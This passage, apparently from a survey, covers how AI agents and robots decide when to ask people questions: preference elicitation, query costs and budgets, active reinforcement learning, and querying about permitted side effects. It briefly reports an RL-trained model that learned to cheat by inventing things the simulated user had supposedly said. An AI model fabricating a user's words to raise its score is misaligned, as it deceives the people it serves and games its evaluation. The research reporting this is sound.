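| CAPE, five questions | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 |

CAPE averaged 80.8, against 68.5 for the model trained with reinforcement learning. A more useful baseline is to assume average preferences and ask nothing, which scored 75.5. CAPE's five questions therefore added a little over five points, or about one point each. An assistant that counts the burden of each question on the user as more than that should skip the questions for a typical user. CAPE always asks five questions, so it doesn't make this decision.

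The choice of questions mattered less than what CAPE had learned about other users. After five answers, the questions CAPE chose had closed 24% of the remaining gap and random ones had closed 21%, so choosing them saved each user about one question. When the researchers removed the links between preferences, further questions helped very little.

The model trained with reinforcement learning was trained on the same profiles, but only through the final scores of its conversations. On the math problems, it asked every user the same sequence of questions, regardless of their answers. CAPE changed its next question in 39% to 62% of the cases where two users gave different answers. Another model, trained to be generally interactive, did so in 28% to 44% of cases but still scored only 20 to 26 on alignment, because it cycled through generic topics such as the user's background.

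In a variant where the simulated user elaborated on each answer, the model trained with reinforcement learning learned to cheat by making up things the user had supposedly said earlier. The simulated user accepted these claims, but a real person would be more likely to object. Real people would also answer less consistently than simulated users, and some would not yet have formed the preferences that CAPE asks about.

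### How often language models stop to ask

Without a method like these, a language model has to judge whether a request needs clarifying. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that models that reasoned step by step asked very few questions, which made their answers noticeably less accurate. More reasoning made them ask even fewer. Above the "low" setting for reasoning effort, GPT-5.4-mini hardly asked for clarification, and other reasoning models showed similar trends. The researchers attribute this to the models spending the extra reasoning on writing a better answer rather than on checking whether they have understood the request.

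Telling a model to ask does not solve the problem. Bose and colleagues took their simulated users from the PrefDisco benchmark, and they cite its finding that 29% of leading models' attempts to find out a user's preferences led to a response that suited the user worse than a generic one. An agent that had a good response model and could ignore unhelpful answers would not do worse on average by asking, so these models were probably asking about the wrong things or drawing the wrong conclusions from the answers.

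These results come from benchmarks with simulated users, and the reasoning tests used small models. Agents in everyday use may ask more often, particularly if their developers have trained them to check before taking risky steps. The number of questions an agent asks would not be enough to judge it by. In the driving study, the method that asked the most questions got the lowest rating for asking at important points. Developers could learn more from how often an answer changes what the agent does next and how often people undo something it did without asking.

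## Costs, budgets and when to stop asking

Every rule for deciding whether to ask compares the value of an answer with a threshold. Myers and colleagues chose theirs to make the comparison with other methods fair, so it doesn't measure how much a question bothers a driver.

### What the price has to cover

Delay is the easiest drawback of asking to quantify, because the baseline objective usually puts a value on time already. Suppose the baseline return in the hall falls by 1 for every ten seconds of travel, and the detour takes 20 seconds longer than the route through the crowd. A question that stops the robot for four seconds reduces the return by 0.4. A perfect answer is worth 1, so the robot should ask only if the interruption bothers the user less than another six seconds of delay would.

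That comparison is hard to make, because annoyance has no natural unit and differs between people. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) suggests that the burden of a question might depend on how long it takes to answer, how many similar questions the person has already seen, and how easy it is to interpret. Waiting for the question can add to the burden too. In the paper's study, 15 people each answered 15 questions to teach a robot arm, and several complained about the wait, because the robot needed about 45 seconds to generate each question. Christiano and colleagues' participants took only three to five seconds to answer, so the computing time alone can make a carefully chosen question take far more of a person's time than a random one.

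Being available to answer takes up a person's time even when the agent asks nothing. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020) make this point in *Active Reinforcement Learning* and suggest a query cost that varies with the situation and that the person could set.

### A price or a fixed budget

A designer who can't name a price may find it easier to set a limit. If N is the number of questions, the agent can solve either of two problems:

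$$\max\ \mathbb E[\text{return}]-c\,\mathbb E[N]\qquad\text{or}\qquad \max\ \mathbb E[\text{return}]\ \ \text{subject to}\ \ N\le B$$

The limit B implies a price, which is its Lagrange multiplier: roughly the return that one more question would add.

The size of this hidden price is easiest to see in a multi-armed bandit, a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses between the same few actions and has to learn which pays best. Efroni, Merlis and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence-Budget Matching for Sequential Budgeted Learning*, study bandits in which the agent may look at its reward only B times in T rounds. With A actions, the best achievable worst-case loss, compared with always choosing the best action, is of order T√(A/B). Differentiating with respect to B gives the implied price:

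$$c=\frac{T\sqrt A}{2B^{3/2}}$$

With four actions, 10,000 rounds and a budget of 100 questions, the loss is about 2,000 and one more question would reduce it by about 10, ignoring constant factors. With a budget of 400, the loss is half as large and one more question would reduce it by about 1.25. A designer who picks 100 because it is a round number therefore implicitly treats each question as eight times as burdensome as a designer who picks 400 does.

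If each question has a cost c, choosing the number of questions B to minimise T√(A/B) + cB gives a total loss that grows as c^(1/3)T^(2/3). This matches the lower bound that Tucker (2023) proves in *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations* for agents that incur a cost c per observation. Multiplying c by eight only doubles the loss, because the agent asks fewer questions.

Some limits on the number of questions don't correspond to any price per question. If answers in the hall are right 90% of the time, a price of 0.5 has the same effect as a limit of one question, because the first answer is worth 0.6 and a second isn't worth its price. If answers are right 80% of the time, no price has that effect, because any price low enough to justify the first question also justifies a second one after the answer "easy-going". The same kind of gap appeared between a minimum baseline return and its multiplier.

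An agent with a budget for questions must also decide when to ask them. Efroni and colleagues show that asking whenever possible works well if situations arise at random and nobody adjusts the budget in response to the agent's behaviour. Otherwise, it can fail badly. Suppose a robot is allowed another question at irregular times that always fall on quiet mornings. If it asks each question immediately, it learns nothing about rush hour. They propose asking only when the uncertainty about an action's reward is wider than about 1/√B, where B is the budget. With a budget of 100, the robot would stop asking about quiet mornings once it knew the reward to within about 0.1, and save the remaining questions.

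*Query-Reward Tradeoffs in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) objects that Efroni and colleagues' algorithm uses its whole budget even when the best action is obvious, which is wasteful. Over T rounds, the number of questions the paper's own method asks grows only with the logarithm of T, so going from 10,000 rounds to 100 million would roughly double the questions. A budget only sets a maximum, so an agent also needs a reason to stop asking earlier.

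### Paying to see a reward

Active reinforcement learning, which Krueger and colleagues first presented at a workshop in 2016, gives the agent such a reason by putting the price into its objective. At each step, the agent chooses an action and decides whether to pay c to see the reward. If i_t is 1 when it pays and 0 when it doesn't, its return is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\big[R(s_t,a_t)-i_t\,c\big]$$

Rewards that the agent doesn't see still count. A person who has stopped rating a robot may still dislike what it does.

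#### Value over the remaining horizon

*Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) illustrates the problem with a medical trial. The two treatments are cheap, but having doctors evaluate the outcome for one more patient costs £5,000. After 200 patients, the difference between the treatments is tiny. Whether to continue depends on how many future patients the result will affect.

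In the hall, an answer worth 0.2 for a single crossing doesn't justify the 0.25 penalty for asking. If the robot will cross the hall 20 times with the same user, the answer is worth 4 and the robot should ask on the first day. By the last crossing, an answer is worth only 0.2 again.

In a bandit, an agent that doesn't ask now will know no more at the next step and will have less time to use what it learns. Krueger and colleagues therefore conclude that the best strategy is to ask for a number of steps and then stop for good. *The Price of Knowledge* (Schur, Lago and Fiez, 2026) proves that an agent loses nothing by doing all its asking first, even if some actions cost more to observe than others. Both results assume that the reward distributions don't change. A robot that gets a new user or moves to another building has reason to start asking again.

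#### Why ordinary methods never ask

Bandit algorithms normally learn by trying actions, since every action reveals its reward. When looking is optional, several standard methods never look:

- An optimistic agent gives uncertain actions a bonus and then acts as if the inflated rewards were known. If they were known, paying to see them would be pointless.
- Thompson sampling draws one set of rewards from the posterior and acts as if it were true, so it fails for the same reason.
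- Q-learning estimates the long-run return of each action from experience. Paying for a reward always scores exactly c lower than taking the same action without paying, so the agent learns not to pay.

Calculating the value of one more observation often doesn't help an agent decide when to stop. Suppose treatment A has worked for six of ten patients and treatment B for five of ten. One more success for B would raise its rate to 6 in 11, or 55%, still below A's 60%, and one more failure for A would lower its rate to 55%, still above B's 50%. Since no single result would change the choice, a myopic agent, which looks only one observation ahead, stops the trial, even though three more successes in a row for B would put it ahead.

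Krueger and colleagues' mind-changing cost heuristic deals with this by estimating how many observations it would take for the second-best action to catch up. The agent keeps paying if

$$c\,\hat m<\alpha\times(\text{expected loss from committing now})$$

where m̂ is that number and α is a setting. For the two treatments, their formula also gives m̂ = 3, so the left-hand side is £15,000. If choosing now would lose an average of £20 per future patient and α is 1, the trial should continue for 1,000 future patients (£20,000) and stop for 500 (£10,000).

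#### How well the methods work

In bandit tests with 10,000 steps, the heuristic never quite beat the best alternative, but its performance held up better when the query cost changed. Krueger and colleagues also tested problems with several states, some of them unavoidable. Every game of chess begins from the same position, for example, so there is no point in asking how good that position is. Methods that estimated the value of each observation did best when many states were unavoidable. In a different environment, they earned higher returns than the other methods but made so many queries that they did worse once query costs were subtracted. Never asking did remarkably well there when the query cost was high.

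Schulze and Evans tried to plan the whole sequence. Their algorithm, BAMCP++, simulates possible futures in which the agent learns from what it sees and uses what it has learned. In an earlier version, the simulated agent often acted at random after asking, so the information seemed useless and the real agent hardly ever asked.

The table compares it with the mind-changing heuristic and with First-N, a simple rule that observes the reward for each action the first N times the agent takes it. In "late fork" problems, the only real choice comes at the end, so most rewards aren't worth observing. In "early fork" problems, the choice comes first and all the rewards matter. Each observation costs 0.5, and higher returns are better.

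| Problem | BAMCP++ | First-N | Mind-changing heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 random problems | 60.2 | 55.7 | 48.5 |
| Late fork, 30 episodes | 28.2 | 26.1 | 25.1 |
| Late fork, 50 episodes | 45.2 | 46.3 | 41.7 |
| Early fork, 30 episodes | 25.9 | 24.5 | 22.8 |
| Early fork, 50 episodes | 41.2 | 43.2 | 40.1 |

The planner, BAMCP++, did better over 30 episodes, and the simple rule, First-N, did better over 50. In a slightly larger early-fork problem with 50 episodes, First-N scored 42.9 and BAMCP++ scored 32.9. The longer problems had many more possible futures, but BAMCP++ ran the same number of simulations. The problems also suited First-N, because their rewards were all about equally noisy, so one value of N worked for every action. Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues add in *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations Supplementary Material* that BAMCP++ needs much more computation than their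 own methods, and that Schulze and Evans tested it on bandits of at most 40 steps. For a long task, asking a fixed number of early questions is a reasonable baseline.

Active reinforcement learning assumes that the agent can get an immediate rating of what it has just done, at a cost. Later work on monitored decision processes relaxes this assumption. In *Beyond Optimism* (2024), an agent may have to push a button or find an expert, for example, before it can see any rewards. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) also covers rewards that the agent can never see. In one example, a path leads to either a treasure chest or a snake, and a cautious agent assumes it leads to the snake and takes a different path to some gold. A robot whose supervisor has gone home could treat unfamiliar shortcuts the same way.

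### Stopping when questions reveal too little

Bıyık and colleagues propose a stopping rule for preference queries chosen by information gain. The robot looks for the question with the highest information gain minus price,

$$\max_q\ \big[I(\theta;o\mid q)-c(q)\big]$$

and stops when even this maximum is negative. Their theorem states that stopping is optimal exactly then. The argument is that information has diminishing returns. If no question is worth its price now, a list of several questions can't be worth its total price, because each one adds at most what it would have revealed by itself.

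The proof covers lists of questions fixed in advance, but a robot can choose its second question after hearing the first answer. Suppose a user's favourite route is equally likely to be any of four, two in the north of a building and two in the south. The robot can ask "north or south?", which the user answers correctly 97% of the time, and gain 0.81 bits. It can also ask whether one particular route is the favourite, which gives 0.81 bits if the answer is always right. If each question costs 0.85 bits, the robot stops under the rule. But if it asks "north or south?" first and then asks about a route on the side the user named, the second answer gives almost a full bit. The two answers together provide 1.80 bits at a cost of 1.70, so by stopping the robot loses about 0.1 bits.

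The researchers tested the rule on four simulated tasks with 100 simulated users. The robot stopped close to the point where total information gained minus total price was highest. However, they had set the price by simulating 100 other users and finding the point at which learning levelled off, so the test shows only that the rule can reproduce a sensible stopping point for new users when somebody already knows roughly where it is.

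A bigger difficulty is that information gain is measured in bits and a person's time isn't, so somebody has to decide how many seconds of attention a bit is worth. No single rate can be right, because some bits affect the robot's behaviour and others don't. With a threshold of 0.8 bits, the robot in the hall would ask where its user would rather wait (0.94 bits), even though the answer can't change its route, and would never ask about the crowd (0.71 bits). EVOI avoids this problem but is harder to calculate.

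### Asking when learning stalls

A robot can also decide when to ask without estimating the value of an answer. *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muraleedharan and Anamika J H, 2025) presents SPARQ, which asks for help when the robot's performance drops by more than a set amount or hasn't improved for a set number of steps. It asks only if it has budget left and a cooldown period has passed since the last question. The person responds with a corrective action, which the robot carries out.

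SPARQ was tested on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a cube, and a program gave the corrections. All the methods trained for 50,000 steps.

| Method | Success | Budget used | Return minus price of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 61% | 0% | 91.1 |
| Ask at random | 100% | 12.6% | 196.6 |
| SPARQ | 100% | 13.2% | 192.4 |
| Always ask | 100% | 26.6% | 198.4 |

SPARQ and asking at random both matched the success rate of always asking with half as many questions, but asking at random used slightly less of the budget and got a higher return than SPARQ. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H attribute this to the simple task, in which help is about equally useful at any time. They argue that SPARQ's advantage is a steadier rate of questions, which should tire people less, although the experiment had no human participants. Always asking had the highest return at the penalty they used,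 0.05 per question, so the robot gained nothing by being selective.

Without an estimate of value, SPARQ can't distinguish a robot that is stuck from one that has stopped improving because it has mastered its task. SPARQ still asked occasional questions after the robot had mastered the task. The researchers suggest adding a rule that ends the questions once the success rate is high enough.

The opposite error, failing to ask when necessary, is more serious for a robot with an incomplete baseline objective. SPARQ measures progress by return or by distance to the goal. A robot that is learning to cut through the crowd faster is making excellent progress by that measure, so it has no reason to ask whether its user minds. The traffic agent that blocked the motorway ramp would not have asked either, for the same reason. SPARQ is better suited to getting help with a task whose reward is correct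 than to finding out what a reward omits.

### Cheap questions, rich questions and tired people

Questions also differ in how much effort they take to answer. "Do you prefer the crowd or the detour?" is easy, but the answer gives at most one bit of information. "How much longer would the detour have to take before you preferred the crowd?" takes more thought, but the answer shows how much extra time the user would accept to avoid the crowd. *QUIVER* (Burnat, 2026) calls the second type an indifference adjustment and presents a method for choosing between the two types of question.

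QUIVER is for design problems with several objectives, where a person's weights on the objectives are unknown. At each step it can ask either type of question or spend part of the same budget evaluating another design. It picks whichever option has the highest expected benefit per unit of cost. It therefore prefers an indifference adjustment to a comparison when

$$\frac{\text{information from adjustment}}{\text{information from comparison}}>\frac{\text{price of adjustment}}{\text{price of comparison}}$$

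Burnat sets the ratio on the right at 1.15, based on an experiment by Haidinger and colleagues in which 83 roofing professionals needed about 15% more time and effort for adjustments. Such figures are rarely based on measurements of people, but results from roofers comparing options may not apply to strangers in a hall.

With simulated users, QUIVER used adjustments for 20% of its questions on an easy problem and 35% on the hardest one. On the hardest problem, its final choice fell short of the best possible by 2.82 on average, compared with 3.77 to 3.90 for methods that only evaluated designs or asked only one type of question. Each average comes from five runs, with standard deviations of 0.9 to 1.5, so the difference could be due to chance. QUIVER spent about 92% of its budget on evaluating designs and asked 36 questions per run, while the methods limited to one type of question asked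 between 347 and 400. Any advantage may therefore have come mostly from asking fewer questions. QUIVER also compares bits per unit of cost for questions with improvement per unit of cost for designs, which again raises the problem of setting an exchange rate between information and improvement.

Burnat also simulates fatigue by making each adjustment more expensive than the last:

$$c(n)=c_0\,(1+\alpha n)$$

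where n is the number of adjustments the person has already made. With α = 0.1, the price doubles after ten. As α rose from 0 to 0.15, QUIVER reduced its total number of questions from 159 to 70, and the share of adjustments fell from 62% to 55%. This shows how the method responds to a rising price, but the price itself is an assumption. Real people might get faster with practice before they get tired.

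Burnat points out that fatigue can also make answers less reliable, and this may matter more than the price. In the hall, an answer loses all its value if its accuracy falls from 80% to 75%, so a small drop in concentration could make further questions pointless even if the person didn't mind answering them. A designer could check for this by timing the answers and repeating a few early questions near the end of a session.

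### Saving questions for later

If being interrupted is worse than answering, the agent can collect its questions and ask them together. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a method that does this during training. Each possible question compares two trajectories, and a vector x records how they differ in features such as time, distance and closeness to people. The matrix

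$$V=\lambda I+\sum x x^{\top}$$

summarises what a set of comparisons could reveal, and its determinant is large when they cover many different directions. The agent keeps gathering pairs of trajectories without asking anything until the determinant has grown by a set factor. It then chooses the most informative pairs and asks about all of them at once.

Suppose there are two features, V starts as the identity matrix, and the first comparison has x = (2, 0), which raises the determinant of V from 1 to 5. A second comparison with the same x would raise it to 9, while one with x = (0, 2) would raise it to 25. The agent asks about the second feature next because it follows D-optimal design, which picks the question that raises the determinant most. It stops choosing questions once the selected ones are as informative as asking about every pair once.

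Because the determinant has to grow by a constant factor each time, the number of batches grows only with the logarithm of the number of training rounds. The number of questions may not fall as much. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues cite a proof that, in the worst case, an agent needs a number of answers proportional to the number of rounds to keep its loss from growing faster than the square root of the number of rounds. In their tests on balancing a pole on a cart, the version that batched and selected its questions reached the highest performance and asked significantly fewer questions than the version that asked about every pair, which used at most 150 comparisons. A program answered the questions, so the tests don't show whether people would prefer one long session to many short interruptions.

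Several people can answer a batch in parallel, but only if the agent is learning something they agree on, such as how to balance a pole. For personal preferences, one user has to answer the whole batch, and the agent keeps acting on its old estimates until the answers arrive. A robot that walks with the same person every day could save its uncertain choices and ask about them in the evening. If it is crossing a hall with a stranger who will then leave, it has to ask before they reach the other side.

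## How limits on policies change the value of asking

Designers can also save people's attention by giving the agent fewer policies to choose between, as Marta and colleagues do with a baseline objective. This approach assumes that people would have rejected the excluded policies anyway, and that having fewer policies leaves fewer questions worth asking.

Both assumptions hold for route D in the hall. No user would choose waiting over the detour, so a limit that rules out waiting does no harm. The limit also stops a robot that chooses questions by information gain from asking its user where they would rather wait.

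### Tightening the limit in the hall

A limit that rules out the detour is harder to defend. The table uses the same assumption as before, that the user is equally likely to be easy-going or wary.

| Slack | Routes allowed | Expected total without asking | Expected total after a perfect answer | Value of a perfect answer | Value of an 80% reliable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A, B, C | 8 | 9 | 1 | 0.2 |
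| 1 | A, B | 6.5 | 7 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 0 | A | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Reducing the slack makes a perfect answer less valuable, but it also lowers the expected total. Even if asking doesn't reduce the total, the robot's expected total with a slack of 1 and a perfect answer is 7, which is less than with a slack of 2 and no answer. If a question reduces the total by 0.6, the robot asks when the slack is 2 and has an expected total of 8.4, but when the slack is 1 it doesn't ask and has an expected total of 6.5. Most of this 1.9 loss falls on wary users, whose total drops from 7.4 to 4.

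A designer can work out which policies are safe to exclude if they know how much preferences could matter. Let m be the largest difference that any user's preferences could make between two policies, and let π\* be the policy with the highest baseline return. Then

$$J_B(\pi^*)-J_B(\pi)>m\;\Longrightarrow\;J_B(\pi)+J_P(\pi)<J_B(\pi^*)+J_P(\pi^*)$$

so π cannot be anybody's favourite. In the hall, m is 8, because a wary user subtracts 8 for the crowd and nothing for the detour. A designer who knew only this figure would need a slack of 8 to be sure of keeping every user's best route. Choosing a much smaller slack means guessing how strongly people feel, which is what the robot was supposed to find out by asking.

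### When a limit makes questions more valuable

Removing a policy can also give the agent more reason to ask. Suppose the robot can take its user past a café, past a playground or along a service corridor, with baseline returns of 10, 10 and 8. Half of all users dislike the playground so much that passing it subtracts 10, the other half dislike the café just as much, and nobody minds the corridor. For these two kinds of user, in that order, the totals are (10, 0) for the café, (0, 10) for the playground and (8, 8) for the corridor.

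Without asking, the robot takes the corridor and gets 8. A perfect answer would raise this to 10, so it is worth 2. If the designer sets the slack to 1, the corridor is no longer allowed. Each of the two remaining routes has an expected total of 5, while a perfect answer still leads to 10, so the answer is now worth 5. If a question reduces the total by 3, the limit makes the robot ask and end up with 7, when it would otherwise have taken the corridor without asking and got 8.

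The corridor suited everyone well enough that the robot didn't need to know which kind of user it had. *The Value of Information and Intensity of Preference* shows that, under fairly general conditions, information is worth most to someone who is indifferent between the options beforehand, and less as their preference for one option grows stronger. The robot prefers the corridor by 3 when it is available, but is indifferent between the remaining options when it isn't.

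The increase from 2 to 5 depends on what the robot already believes and how informative the answer is. Suppose the robot is 80% sure that its user dislikes the playground, and it can ask a question with two equally likely answers, one that would make it certain and one that would lower the probability to 60%. With all three routes available, the café and the corridor are both worth 8 before the question. The robot takes the café after the first answer, for 10, and the corridor after the second, for 8, so asking adds 1 on average. Without the corridor, it takes the café after either answer, so asking adds nothing.

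Whitmeyer (2026), in *Making Information More Valuable*, proves that a change to the options makes all information at least as valuable as before, whatever the starting beliefs, only if it makes the best expected payoff a more convex function of those beliefs. Removing options does this only if all the removed options, or all the remaining ones, were already dominated. To illustrate the effect of adding a compromise option, Whitmeyer describes a doctor who must either put a cast on an injured hand or leave it alone. If the insurer also starts to cover gentle exercises, weak evidence about whether the hand is broken may become worthless, because the doctor would prescribe the exercises either way.

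A designer therefore can't assume that a tighter limit will mean fewer questions. Hilton (1981), in *The Determinants of Information Value*, concluded that features of the decision setting have no consistent effect on the value of information. However, giving the agent a separate decision that depends on the same unknown always makes information more valuable. De Lara (2026), in *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable*, proves that no other kind of change does this for every possible source of information. If the robot also had to choose between a crowded lift and the stairs, an answer about crowds would help with both choices.

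### Questions the agent sees no reason to ask

With a slack of zero, every question in the hall has an EVOI of zero, including the question of whether the limit is right. The designer might be willing to allow the detour, but the calculation cannot account for this because it uses the same set of policies before and after the answer.

The remedy is to let the answer change the set of policies the agent may use. In the first term of the EVOI formula, the agent then chooses from the policies allowed after it hears the answer, instead of from those allowed now.

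Suppose there is a 50% chance that the designer would raise the slack from 0 to 2. Asking the designer is then worth 0.5 × (8 − 6) = 1. If the robot could also ask the user after a "yes" and get a perfect answer, the two questions together would be worth 0.5 × (9 − 6) = 1.5, before subtracting the penalty for asking.

This works when the reward is right and only the limit is too strict. If the reward is wrong, as it was for the car that blocked the ramp, the agent will also misjudge what it would gain from a looser limit.

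### Asking which side effects are allowed

Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, designed an agent that asks about its limits. In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch as quickly as is safe. The shortest path would dirty a carpet. Two other paths each involve opening a door and moving one of two boxes, which may hold something fragile. A longer path only requires opening the door. The robot's reward function rewards speed, but the robot doesn't know which of these changes its user would mind.

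The robot describes the world by features, such as the state of the carpet or the position of a box, and sorts them into three groups. It knows that it may change the free features and must not change the locked ones. It treats the unknown features as locked until the user permits a change. To find the best policy under these rules, it solves

$$\max_x\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,r(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad x(s,a)=0\ \text{ wherever a locked or unknown feature has changed}$$

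where x(s, a) is the policy's occupancy measure for action a in state s. Further constraints make these numbers consistent with how the world works. This is a linear program, which standard software can solve if the number of states is manageable.

#### Finding the features that matter

Many features aren't worth asking about because the robot would leave them alone even if it had permission to change them. To find the others, the robot first works out its best policy as if it were free to change every unknown feature. In the example, this policy crosses the carpet. The robot then locks the carpet and plans again, and its new path opens the door and moves a box. It keeps replanning, locking different combinations of the features its plans have changed, until no new ones appear. None of these plans changes a third box or another door, so the robot never asks about them.

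Zhang and colleagues prove that this procedure finds every policy that would be best under some combination of permissions. In the worst case, the number of plans doubles with each additional relevant feature, but the robot can skip combinations whose best policy it already knows, as it does for 11 of the 16 in the example.

#### Choosing a question by minimax regret

The robot may interrupt its user once, to ask about at most k features. It has no probabilities for the answers, so it can't calculate an expected value. Instead, it chooses the question with the smallest maximum regret, a criterion that *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) applies to questions about rewards. Let F be the set of features that the user would allow the robot to change, and let u(q, F) be the return of the robot's best safe policy after the user has answered question q. The maximum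 regret of q is

$$\mathrm{MR}(q)=\max_{q',\,F}\big[u(q',F)-u(q,F)\big]$$

This is the most that the robot could lose by asking q instead of some other question q′.

Suppose the robot has a safe path worth 2 and can ask about only one of two other paths, one across the carpet worth 10 and one through the door worth 7. If it asks about the carpet, the worst case is that the user allows only the door, and the robot gets 2 when it could have had 7, a regret of 5. If it asks about the door, the worst case is that the user allows only the carpet, and the regret is 10 − 2 = 8. To minimize its maximum regret, the robot asks about the carpet.

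Asking about the carpet would be a poor choice if the user almost certainly cares about it. If the chance of permission is 5% for the carpet and 90% for the door, asking about the carpet gains 0.05 × 8 = 0.4 on average, while asking about the door gains 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Minimax regret is useful when the robot has no idea what its user will allow, but it ignores probabilities like these when the robot has them.

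The number of possible questions grows quickly with k, so Zhang and colleagues developed an algorithm, MMRQ-k, that avoids checking them all. It starts with one question and finds the policy the robot would most regret being unable to use. It adds the features that this policy changes to a pool, tries other questions about features in the pool, and stops when the pool no longer grows. They prove that the best question from the pool is also the best overall. In one of their layouts, the algorithm considers only three carpets, however many there are, but in another it has to check every pair.

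#### What the experiments measured

The researchers tested MMRQ-k on a 6 × 6 grid with ten randomly placed carpets, over 1,500 trials. MMRQ-k found the same questions as an exhaustive search in much less time. A greedy method often did as well when the robot could ask about only one or two features, and random questions did well when it could ask about nearly all the features. The advantage of MMRQ-k was largest when the robot could ask about four out of ten relevant features.

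These comparisons scored each question by its maximum regret, which MMRQ-k minimises, so MMRQ-k was certain to come first. A fairer test used average regret, given a probability that the user would permit each change. MMRQ-k still beat the greedy method except when permission was very likely or very unlikely.

The safety guarantee holds even if the robot asks a poor question, because the robot changes only what its user has allowed. A rushed or approximate search for a question can lead to an unhelpful one, but not to a forbidden side effect. However, the robot must know how its actions affect every feature, and the list of features must include everything the user cares about. For example, if the list omits the cat, the robot won't ask whether it may let the cat out.

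### When the robot knows no safe policy

MMRQ-k improves on a safe policy that the robot already has. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020), Zhang, Durfee and Singh consider a robot that doesn't have one, because every path to the switch changes something it hasn't asked about. They also require the robot to reach its goal, since otherwise it could avoid disturbing anything by standing still. The robot asks about one feature at a time until it finds a safe policy or proves that none exists. It now has a probability that the user will permit each change, and it tries to ask as few questions as possible on average.

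Suppose a robot has two routes. Both require opening a door, after which one crosses a carpet and the other requires moving a box. The task is impossible if every route contains a locked feature. The robot can show that a safe route exists by finding a free feature in every irreducible infeasible set, which is a minimal set of features that would block every route if all of them were locked. Here, one such set contains only the door and the other contains the carpet and the box.

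Each question can therefore make progress towards either conclusion. If p is the probability that a feature is free, the simpler of the researchers' two rules gives it the score

$$p\times(\text{share of blocking sets containing it})+(1-p)\times(\text{share of routes containing it})$$

counting only the sets and routes that earlier answers haven't settled. If p is 0.5 for the door and 0.6 for the carpet and the box, the door scores 0.5 × ½ + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75, and the other two score 0.5 each. The robot asks about the door first and needs 1.7 questions on average, which is the best possible. A robot that started with the feature most likely to be free on the most promising route would need 2.24.

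This rule can take more questions than necessary when a safe route is unlikely. If p is 0.9 for the door but 0.1 for the carpet and the box, the chance that any route is safe is 17%. The simple rule still starts with the door and takes 2.71 questions on average. The second rule estimates how many questions each conclusion would take and weights the estimates by how likely each conclusion is. It starts with the carpet or the box and takes 2.09 questions on average.

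In simulations with 10 to 14 carpets, both rules asked close to the fewest possible questions on average. Finding the exact optimum took about 41 seconds per question with 14 carpets, and the rules were much faster. The second rule also did best on a larger grid with 40 carpets, where the researchers gave the robot five seconds to list routes and blocking sets. The guarantees are weaker than for MMRQ-k. Theory supports a greedy choice if the robot knows in advance whether a safe policy exists, but the researchers have no bound for a robot that is still trying to find out.

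The method also doesn't account for the burden of a question or the value of the task, so the robot keeps asking even if the switch hardly matters. It treats all safe policies as equally good while it searches, although it can use the 2018 method afterwards to look for a better one.

### Later work

*Expectation Alignment* objects that methods like these assume the written reward is true. In its example, a supervisor has confused two buttons, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one. Any reward that makes sense to this supervisor will lead the robot to press the wrong button. The paper's agent therefore asks which states it must reach and which it must avoid. In grid tests, it asked between 1.4 and 14.25 questions on average and took less than five minutes even on the largest grids. MMRQ-k, with every feature unknown and two features per question, solved none of the problems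 within 30 minutes because it had too many policies to list. However, the *Expectation Alignment* agent has to know what the supervisor believes about the environment, which a real robot would first need to learn.

Other researchers learn the limits from different kinds of evidence. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) infers an unstated safety constraint from people's preferences. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) chooses start and goal points around a region the robot estimates to be off limits, so that new demonstrations show where the boundary lies.

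*Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback* (2026) presents the closest recent method to that of Zhang and colleagues. Its robot learns penalties for side effects and chooses both where to ask and what form the answer should take, such as approving an action or physically moving the robot's arm. It favours forms that provide a lot of information for little effort and that the person is likely to agree to. It can stop asking once its predictions are close enough to the answers it has received.

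Thirty people used the method to teach a robot arm to deliver objects without hitting fragile ones. The average penalty for side effects was 3.83, compared with 11.55 when the robot asked in random places and 10.50 when it asked only for demonstrations. An earlier method that also chose between forms of feedback scored 5.00, within about one standard error of the new method's result. People rated the new method's workload slightly lower than the earlier one's, but the difference was not statistically significant.

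This robot treats every action as safe until it learns otherwise, which is the opposite of Zhang and colleagues' assumption. It adds the learned penalties to the task reward, so a large enough reward can outweigh them. This lets the robot act when some harm is unavoidable, but it may break something before it has asked.
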